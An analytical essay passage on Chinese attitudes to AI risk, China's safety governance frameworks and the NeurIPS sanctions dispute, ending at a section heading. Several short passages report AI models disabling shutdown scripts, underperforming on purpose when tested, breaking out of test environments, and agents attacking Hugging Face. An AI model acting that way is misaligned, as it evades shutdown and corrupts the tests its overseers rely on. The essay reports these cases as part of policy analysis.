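In mid-September an engineer at DeepSeek posted his thoughts about the future of AI on WeChat. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026), following the South China Morning Post, names him as Liu Shengyu. He appears to be the engineer whom Nikkei Asia quoted on 7 October. According to NDTV Profit's account of the Nikkei report, that engineer rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

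The passages ABC Color quotes are more about ownership than speed. Liu wanted everyone to have open and cheap access to the most advanced systems, not for Anthropic to control them. He feared that a few companies would concentrate the resources and make it ever harder for people to rise in society. He compared this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu was writing in a personal capacity, so his post is not DeepSeek's official position.

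His objection follows from how Chinese developers compete. DeepSeek and several of its rivals release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. An engineer at such a company could see an agreement among the leading American laboratories as a few suppliers of closed models deciding when everyone else gets better systems. The same engineer might still accept a safety test that applied equally to all developers.

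Nikkei also counted 16 models that Chinese developers, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, had released in a single month, which NDTV Profit reads as a sign that Chinese firms have little interest in slowing down. The releases show that these firms did not stop, but companies plan releases long in advance, and OpenAI, whose chief executive endorsed the slowdown, had also released a new model in early September. The count is weak evidence of how Chinese companies would respond to a limit that also bound their American rivals.

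### The Hong Kong forum

Some of China's senior AI advisers addressed the slowdown more directly on 2 December 2026, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Amodei and Sam Altman had published new essays on 30 November. Amodei's essay included five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

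"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that he still supported restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

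Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on China's AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation, and wanted companies to be required to report incidents. He also asked China and the United States to align their definitions of an AI accident so that the incident channel they had announced in September could work.

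Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. DonanımHaber reports that he thought recursive self-improvement was already under way, but preferred to focus on how models behave rather than slow their development. His warning could also support the case for slowing down, because a developer that cannot tell beforehand when a model will become dangerous has a reason to move more slowly or test more often before it trains the next one.

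Gao's exception and Amodei's speed limit may overlap. An AI system that designs its successor with little human involvement could well produce one with different goals, and Gao would then want restrictions. But Amodei would limit the process before anyone had shown that a particular system was dangerous, while Gao would restrict only systems with particular dangerous abilities.

### Refusing a slowdown and accepting rules

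Gao and Gong rejected a general slowdown but asked for safety rules in the same discussion. Guo called for safeguards without saying whether development should slow. The day before, China had published a new version of its AI safety framework. According to MIRI, Xue, Zeng and Yao have all expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly, so Xue opposes slowing down despite taking the danger seriously.

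Haber.ba's *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine* quotes two analysts who draw a similar distinction. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thought China was definitely not ready to accept a slowdown on terms set by American companies. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thought Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assume.

However, one Chinese critic, Liu Dian of Fudan University, objected to safety rules themselves, or at least to rules that established leaders write. He told Global Times that stricter testing, outside audits and compliance requirements would burden later entrants more than those leaders. This is a standard argument against regulation, and David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made nearly the same one about Amodei's proposal.

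American politicians rejected the slowdown too. Global Times reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and The Insider notes that Donald Trump dismissed the idea on the day of Guo's first remarks. The essay's attempt to reassure Americans about their lead thus failed to persuade their president, and it gave Chinese commentators their best argument against the essay.

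### What six appeals can show

Some Chinese scientists signed neutral texts in the table, while no prominent Chinese figure joined the American-centred ones. This comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, because no two of the six texts differ in only one respect. The two that give the United States a special role are also the most recent, and they came from company employees and a chief executive instead of non-profits. The first was open only to people at the frontier companies, and the second was not open for signature.

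The position of the Chinese companies changed over the same years. In 2023, Zhou Hongyi estimated that they were two years behind, but Global Times cites a Stanford report that put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% in 2026. A slowdown at the frontier would now interrupt their work as well. The two countries also had new disputes over chips and distillation. Any of these changes could have made the same text less welcome.

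The 2023 reactions suggest that an appeal's wording sometimes affects why people refuse to join more than whether they refuse. The pause letter did not mention China, but iFlytek's Du Lan still rejected it, arguing that nobody can stop technology. Global Times published similar objections that year. In 2026, when the newspaper responded to a text that openly favoured an American lead, its analysts talked about containment instead. Gao's remark in Hong Kong that development is paramount could have been made in either year.

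In London, Yao and Zhang Yaqin joined Western scientists at a meeting that produced a 2026 declaration on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the participants drafted the text themselves, and it calls on states in general to recognise a common threat. Senior Chinese scientists could evidently still sign an international appeal despite worse relations, which helps to separate the effect of an appeal's wording from the effect of the year it appeared.

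Still, they were professors who had helped write the text, and it did not ask anyone to build AI more slowly. A better test would be to send two versions of an appeal to randomly chosen halves of a group of Chinese researchers and company engineers. Both versions would have the same demand and organiser, but one would address the US government and the other the governments of all countries with a frontier AI company. If the engineers signed neither version, something other than the addressee would be keeping them out.

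## How AI risk is discussed inside China

Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites speeches and articles by Chinese scientists, most of them in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. The earliest dates from 2015, eight years before the pause letter. They are evidence against what Thomas Mahnken of CSBA, a Washington think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025, when he said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks of AI. The signatures on Western appeals, taken alone, could give the same impression.

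### One word for safety and security

The double meaning of *anquan* ("safety" and "security"), which made Zhou Hongyi's post hard to translate, also complicates the title page of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The committee's Chinese name and the framework's Chinese title both contain *anquan*, but the official English translations use "Cybersecurity" for the committee and "Safety" for the framework.

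The committee's list of risks to *anquan* includes invented answers, biased training data and robots that injure people. It also includes models that hide their abilities from testers, and certain countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

The framework also includes political and cultural risks. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling warning on AI risk"), a column in South Korea's OhmyNews, mentions illegal content that threatens the state's ideology, campaigns to influence how a population thinks, and the loss of cultural diversity. The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

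An older TC260 standard for generative AI combines political content and loss of control in the same way. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes its instruction that companies be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, or copy or modify itself. The committee also told companies to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day, and it listed content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system as one of the main security risks.

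Translating *anquan* as "safety" can make the Chinese and Western debates look closer than they are. According to Singer and colleagues, the safety assessments required of Chinese companies under the 2023 rules for generative AI focused mainly on preventing politically sensitive output. An English reader may assume they test for dangerous abilities. Similarly, an American negotiator who agreed to cooperate on "AI safety" might find that his Chinese counterpart wanted to discuss chip exports.

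Translating it as "security" can have the opposite effect. The older standard is known in English as a set of security requirements, so someone searching for Chinese work on "AI safety" could easily miss its passage on models that copy themselves. English speakers don't strictly separate the two ideas either. Britain, for example, has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

"Consciousness" is another misleading translation. In 2021 Huang Tiejun of Peking University and six co-authors named "uncontrollability of consciousness" as a source of risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match the full range of human abilities. In English the phrase suggests machines with feelings. Logogram interprets the term as covering what Western researchers call situational awareness (a system's understanding of its own position) and scheming (secretly working against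 its overseers). If so, Huang and his co-authors were describing a concern that is standard in the West. But they also used the word for something like the human ability to learn quickly, so some of the confusion comes from their own usage.

### Scientists who warn of catastrophe

Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In remarks that MIRI quotes, he said that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. In 2023 and March 2024, he suggested that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants. He argued that humans who are unkind to other forms of life can hardly expect a superintelligence to be kind to them.

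The comparison is imperfect because ants did not design humans, whereas engineers have some influence over what an AI system aims to do. Zeng doubts that this influence is enough. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough to avoid a catastrophe.

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He was blunter than Zeng, saying at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people. In June 2025 he warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. If he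 is right, tests will become less reliable as models become more dangerous, because the models could deceive the people testing them.

Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which was among the first in China to develop large language models. In 2015 he wrote that there was no fundamental barrier to building a "superbrain" that surpassed the human brain. He said it could run indefinitely, cooperate on any scale and improve itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that humanity might meet devils instead of angels.

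Logogram also identifies Huang as a signatory of the pause letter, which raises the number of known Chinese signatories from five to six. Because his laboratory had built large models, he may have had more to lose from a pause than the others.

In mid-2025 Huang claimed, implausibly, that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. In the same interview, he said that people should respond to the risks by strengthening defences rather than slowing development. This assumes that the defences will be ready in time. Huang has called for investing as much in dealing with the risks as in development, but doubted that this was realistic.

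Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, talks less about extinction than about the imbalance between work on safety and work on capability. His "AI-45° Law" says that the two should advance equally, forming a 45-degree line when plotted against each other. The rule is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit of measurement. It also does not specify whether a laboratory that has fallen behind on safety should slow the development of its models or hire more safety researchers.

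Zhou and his colleagues have also sorted safety methods into three layers. The most basic methods train a model to approximately follow human wishes, those in the second layer let people intervene in what the model does, and those in the third let the model reflect on its own values. Logogram considers this more a sketch of research areas than a plan, partly because some of the methods, such as ways of understanding a model's inner workings, are still research goals.

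### The case for reliability and development first

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, has concentrated on existing systems. In 2022 he told a conference in Wuzhen that people had already lost control of machines while machine intelligence was still rudimentary, though they had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence. He was referring to the difficulty of controlling neural networks. He considered deepfake fraud a serious present danger but dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons.

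Zhang wants a new generation of AI that combines the explicit knowledge of early expert systems with the later method of learning from data, which should make AI more reliable and easier to explain. But he doesn't expect complete control, because he thinks a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise their flaws. He doesn't dismiss the long-term danger, and has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if machines develop a consciousness of their own.

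Those who put development or openness first may also acknowledge the risks. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, defended China's open-source models in a February 2025 newspaper article. She was arguing against the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had warned that openly releasing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

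An incident in July 2026 gives her argument some support. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because more restricted American models had proved less useful. But attackers can download the same model, so the case doesn't answer Bengio's objection. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. The committee also criticises closed models, because outsiders find it hard to audit their rules.

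Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can keep under control, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

In the 2026 framework, TC260 calls promoting innovation the first priority. It wants regulators to keep pace with the technology, let companies make mistakes in supervised trials, and step in when dangers appear. This approach depends on dangers growing slowly enough for officials to react. But in the 2025 version, the committee described a sudden leap in machine intelligence, which would leave officials little time.

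People who doubt altogether that AI is dangerous are easier to find in the 2023 and 2024 surveys about pausing AI development than among the Chinese scientists whom Western writers quote. The scarcity of well-known sceptics may reflect how Western writers choose quotations more than what Chinese scientists think.

### How to read the public statements

Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. MIRI compiled *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* to demonstrate a willingness to coordinate. Such collections can show that prominent people hold a view, but they would look much the same whether a tenth or nine-tenths of Chinese AI scientists shared it. To estimate the proportion, someone would have to review every talk at a large Chinese conference, including those that never mention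 catastrophe.

Logogram notes that experienced figures avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines and that some promote messages they have received from officials. Speakers have more freedom when the leadership has not yet reached a clear position.

The date of a statement therefore matters. In April 2025 a Politburo study session called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi Jinping repeated the list in July 2026, adding that AI must always remain under human control, and TC260 used almost the same words in September. A scientist who calls for early-warning systems now may be following the official line. Huang in 2015, and Zeng when he signed the pause letter in March 2023, had much less official language to repeat, so their words are better evidence of what they believed.

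The warnings are unlikely to be mainly a show for foreigners, because most of the speeches Logogram cites were in Chinese and nobody promoted them abroad. A scientist may still talk about safety to appear far-sighted. That seems most plausible for someone who came to the subject recently and says little of substance about it.

### An association without its own staff

Zeng, Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua are leading members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries. The association held its launch event in Paris in February 2025, and Fu published an article about it on 12 February. MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, but may have confused this with the publication date of a study of the association by Singer and colleagues, which MIRI cites.

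CnAISDA had no single founder. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, a group of well-connected Chinese academics and former officials began working towards a Chinese one. During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that already mentioned a national network. By making the association a coalition of existing institutions, the government avoided choosing among the competing groups.

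The association's members include Tsinghua, whose address and telephone number the association uses, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Two research bodies linked to the industry ministry are also members. One of them, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little to do with AI in particular, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industry's interests.

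As of June 2025, CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, and it did not test models. Britain's institute, by contrast, began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government. Fu said it had government support, but it was unclear from which ministry.

Its name also depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The website, aimed at foreigners, seemed to exist only in English.

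CnAISDA may already be losing its international role. The Geopolitechs analysis *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the World AI Cooperation Organization will replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. In the 2026 framework, TC260 names that organisation as a platform for international cooperation on safety, which fits the prediction but does not confirm it.

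### Three versions of the safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework has more influence on domestic policy. TC260 first published it in September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since. The committee worked on the third version with research institutes and companies under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the news agency Xinhua's website (新华网). The participants included two bodies close to the regulator. OhmyNews reports that 26 organisations took part.

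The committee has gradually become more specific about loss of control. The table's sources are the 2026 text, SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, OhmyNews, and Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which is based on a Reuters report.

| Version | Released | On loss of control | Other new features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | First general list of risks and countermeasures |
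| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | The same might follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Principles for grading risks; effects on jobs and ethics |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Reported cases of models that resisted shutdown or misled testers | Agents and robots; five grades of risk; supervised trials |

In the first version, the committee said it could not rule out loss of control. Two years later, it cited industry reports that some models had disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broken out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It named no models or companies, but the last case closely matches the attack on Hugging Face. In the preface, the committee also warned that AI was beginning to improve itself and that its speed and direction might escape human control.

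The May 2026 policy on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, has more immediate consequences for companies. In it, the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision.

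In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the framework a standards roadmap. According to OhmyNews, officials turn it into national standards and then industry rules, which companies apply in their own work. China has begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world.

Officials acknowledge that testing has not caught up with these plans. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio broadcaster's website, Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's data and technology centre said that gaps in regular professional testing urgently needed to be filled. He mentioned contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. Another official described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and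 regulators do spot checks. Wang's remarks suggest that this system is still incomplete.

### What companies have signed and what they do

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers from several countries promised to write safety frameworks setting the levels of risk at which they would take protective measures. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025.

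Singer and colleagues count 17 signatories to a domestic version of the Seoul commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the industry ministry guides. They include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, none of which is among the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul text. This suggests that large Chinese companies are more willing to make safety promises when a body close to their own government asks, though the wording of the domestic commitments may also have made them easier to accept.

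When some Chinese companies talk about AI risk, they mean social harm or security flaws rather than loss of control. At a Beijing seminar in July 2026, the chief operating officer of the social media company Weibo warned that AI could erode social trust and disrupt public opinion, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*. The chief scientist of 360 reported that his team had found 23 security flaws in the AI agent OpenClaw and ten related products. This is practical safety work, but it concerns users' computers and data rather than whether a more capable model would obey its makers.

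In August 2026, outside researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The incident shows that a Chinese model can evade restrictions, as American models have done. It is much weaker evidence about whether Moonshot had tested for this before release or changed anything afterwards.

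Several members of CnAISDA run their own tests. Some check for content that could damage China's image, and others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge. Publishing the methods and results would make it easier, especially for tests that led a company to change its model.

Spending and staff numbers are better evidence of priorities than speeches. Zhou Bowen and Huang both talk about the dangers of AI, but only Zhou's Shanghai laboratory appears to have put substantial resources into studying them. According to Logogram, the laboratory has one of the largest and strongest groups of safety researchers in China and has done much of the country's best work on testing for dangerous abilities. Huang's academy in Beijing has not produced much safety research, despite his calls for more investment.

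The strongest sign that loss of control had become a priority in China would be a company giving up revenue for safety, for example by postponing a model because it had deceived its testers. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products after the rules took effect in August. The state can therefore hold back a launch, but these delays are much weaker evidence that loss of control is a priority, because the rules were mainly about political content.

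## How access rules and costs keep people out, and which risks then go undiscussed

A scientist in Beijing who fears that AI may escape human control can say so at a Chinese conference, but to say it at a meeting abroad she needs an invitation, a visa, travel money and good English. To influence the meeting's decisions, she or a colleague also needs paid time to read drafts and write comments for months before and after it. Lacking any one of these is enough to keep her out, and a different one may stop a researcher in Nairobi or Tehran.

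### From an invitation to a say in the result

For the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and the French company Mistral AI, together with several start-ups. They discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries, but not China, and none of the companies that Tanner and colleagues name is Chinese. The absence of Chinese executives from the lunch is therefore no evidence of whether they would have wanted to attend.

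Visa rules keep some researchers away from conferences. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, has never been to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, partly because American visas are hard for him to get. He says in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* that an Iranian has to spend a lot of time on the application and that no conference is worth it. Someone counting researchers by employer would record him as British and miss the reason for his absence. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) said that year's conference would be in Sydney, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris, so people who cannot easily enter the United States could attend in two other places.

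Scholars can lose access to conference funding for political reasons. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, took applications from Chinese scholars for help with the cost of attending NeurIPS, but stopped on 27 March 2026 because of a dispute with the organisers. The foundation behind NeurIPS funds projects that broaden participation in AI, but it chose only six of 134 applications in 2026.

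Taking part online costs less, but only for people with a good connection. Okolo and Raji cite internet use of 37% in Africa and 67% worldwide. In low-income countries it is 27%. Chan and colleagues write that people in the Global South pay more for access than people in rich countries.

Language keeps people out long before they could apply to a conference. Okolo and Raji note that many of the best-known universities with AI degrees are in the United States and Britain, and that many AI degree courses are taught in English. A student in Maputo or Vientiane may have to master English before she can study AI properly. An estimated 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text in any language by age ten.

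Influence also takes staff. In July 2026, Geneva hosted the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance from 6 to 7 July, the AI for Good summit from 7 to 10 July, and a forum on the information society from 6 to 10 July. A government with one official for the subject had to choose between three meetings on 7 July. A high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai began ten days later. Preparation for the Global Dialogue alone included six months of consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. A large foreign ministry can divide this work among several people, but a small one has to skip most of it. This may be one reason why 118 countries had joined none of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisory body counted in 2024.

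### The network of AI safety institutes

Some governments have permanent staff for this kind of work. After the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up institutes to study and test advanced models (Segun, Adams and colleagues, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, 2025). These institutes and similar government offices formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

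The founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes did not include China or any Latin American country, and Kenya was the only one from Africa. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, so Kenya had joined without one. It could take part in discussions but would have found it hard to contribute to joint tests of models.

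Several Chinese laboratories test models, but the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to these institutes, does not. Even if it had been invited, the association could have contributed to joint tests only through its member organisations.

Chinese institutions have since looked for partners elsewhere. Tanner and colleagues report that, during the AI for Good summit in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. If many agree, Chinese testers could do similar work outside the network. The two groups might then reach different conclusions about the same model without comparing their tests.

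### A sanctions list at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), run by a non-profit foundation in California, is a general scientific meeting, not a safety forum. It matters to the safety debate because AI researchers get to know each other at such conferences, and organisers of letters and panels tend to start with people they know.

Excluding China from NeurIPS would exclude a very large part of the field. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to an analysis cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports on research by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, who traced 10,280 of that year's 25,677 authors. About 4,100 of those they traced now work in China and 3,500 in the United States.

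China's share of the traced authors is thus about 40%. With these authors as the reference group, China's ratio for the UN's scientific panel is R = 5/40 = 0.13, less than half its ratio relative to population. This figure is rough because Ma and Yang could trace only authors who keep detailed profiles of their education and employment.

On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers published the handbook for the December conference. They wrote that American law left them "unable to accept or publish submissions" from anyone on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, the list of Specially Designated Nationals, or from anyone they reasonably believed to be affiliated with a listed party. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* quotes this clause. But the handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers a broader set of restrictions than that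 list.

The link made the rule look much wider. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) names Huawei, a former sponsor of NeurIPS, and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies that could no longer submit papers. The Wire China also mentions SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, and reports that the ban appeared to extend to their collaborators. It is unclear how many Chinese institutions the rule would have affected. Global Times puts the number of sanctioned Chinese entities at 873, while The Wire China refers to dozens in the database.

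Chinese scientific societies reacted within two days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange. It asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or do work for it, such as reviewing. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences unless the organisers corrected the rule. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day and planned to remove NeurIPS from its own list. The China Society of Image and Graphics also protested.

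On 27 March CAST also announced, in its *Statement* (2026), that it would spend its NeurIPS travel money on Chinese conferences, or on international ones that respect the rights of Chinese scholars. Researchers applying for CAST projects could no longer list a NeurIPS 2026 paper among their main achievements. However, CAST would still recognise a paper's academic influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it fairly.

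Researchers outside China also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review for the conference, although she had no link to a listed institution or sanctioned country. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in the United States, told The Transmitter that the policy as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

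The organisers apologised on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. In a statement that was still on the conference website in late November, they blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team (NeurIPS, 2026). They said they had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than they have to follow, and had never meant to go beyond their legal obligations. They replaced the link, clarified the text, and wrote that their policy now matched that of other international conferences and their own past practice.

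Their explanation is plausible, because the original clause mentioned only the narrower list and the wider exclusion came from the link. The boycott may still have made them correct the mistake sooner. They apologized on the same day as CAST's statement and two days after the first call for a boycott, but by then researchers in other countries were also complaining.

### What the apology did not undo

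The organisers withdrew the broad exclusion, but after the apology the handbook still stated that the foundation operates under American jurisdiction and must comply with American sanctions. A later version, online in late November, reduces the section on institutional eligibility to one line that refers readers to US State Department guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026). A researcher at a Chinese institute under some kind of American restriction would have to work out alone whether she may submit.

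Roudi thought the organisers should at least say whether they had asked the Treasury for exemptions. Such a request might succeed. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, which allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to keep editing research from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

CAST did not withdraw its measures after the apology. In mid-April The Wire China reported that the association still would not count NeurIPS papers when assessing scientists' work. A researcher at a Chinese university told the magazine he was unsure whether to submit, partly because his co-authors in other regions and companies had different priorities. Another Chinese scientist, who had helped oversee NeurIPS reviewing in earlier years, said many of his peers had decided not to submit. They feared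 that others in China would consider a paper there "politically incorrect" and that it would hurt their careers.

In March, the main obstacle for most Chinese researchers was an American sanctions tool applied by a Californian foundation. By April, researchers at universities not under sanctions had more to fear from institutions in China. CAST's rules applied to all Chinese applicants for its funding, including those the American restrictions had not affected, although the rules did not forbid anyone to submit.

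The China Computer Federation made its threat conditional and may not have carried it out. In late May, myhuiban's *Conference Information*, a third-party listing, still gave NeurIPS the federation's top grade, A, although the listing could easily have been out of date. In November, the organising committee named on the NeurIPS website included people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group, so at least some researchers had not joined the boycott. The effect on papers is harder to judge. The best evidence would be the share from Chinese institutions in December 2026 compared with the year before, though a fall could have other causes.

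On 13 April, 16 societies affiliated with CAST published a joint initiative on AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*, they included societies for automation, electronics, computer science and AI. They wrote that human well-being should guide AI research, that security should be the baseline requirement for research and governance, and that all countries should participate equally in both. They opposed "technological hegemony, academic barriers, exclusive 'small circles,'" and unreasonable monopolies.

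Xinhua's report ends by recalling the NeurIPS boycott, and the complaint about academic barriers clearly fits it. But the passages Xinhua quotes do not mention the conference, and Chinese officials had made similar demands for equal participation before. The societies also called for more international exchange less than three weeks after some Chinese societies called for a boycott. They might reply that they had boycotted an unequal exchange, but by then NeurIPS had withdrawn the rule that made it look unequal, and CAST had not restored the travel money.

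*US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July the foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, moved from case-by-case approval to a full ban on working with restricted entities and their employees. An American professor with a grant from the foundation could not work with a colleague at a restricted Chinese laboratory, even if both studied how to keep AI systems under control.

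Joint Chinese-American work on AI peaked in 2019 and then declined, according to Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from 25 years. Mengye Ren of New York University, a former communications chair of NeurIPS, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at another American university said that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. He blamed a general tendency to overreact for the sake of safety, which now leads some people to avoid contacts that no rule forbids.

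### What governments put first

The people who get past these barriers also decide what people discuss at a meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's July dialogue. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions to use and oversee AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

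This is probably because most of the UN's 193 member states are not rich and do not train advanced models. A health ministry that cannot afford to run an AI system has more immediate reason to care about getting one than about whether the next American model will deceive its testers. Companies, academics and campaigners can more easily take access for granted, especially those from countries that have it.

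This explanation is hard to test because the published ranking groups participants by type of organisation, not by country. The split could be mainly geographical if most of the academics and campaigners came from Europe and North America, but if many came from Africa and Asia, it would show that governments and their own citizens want different things. The ranking also doesn't show how close the options were. Capacity-building would come first in a group where 31% chose it and 30% chose safety, just as it would in a group where 80% chose it.

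A meeting attended only by governments with an AI safety institute might well have put safety first. Observers could easily have concluded that the world's governments agreed on this, even though the agreement resulted from who was invited. Rich governments also differ in their priorities. In Geneva, the American representative talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the European Union warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible scientific baseline.

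### What African researchers want counted as AI safety

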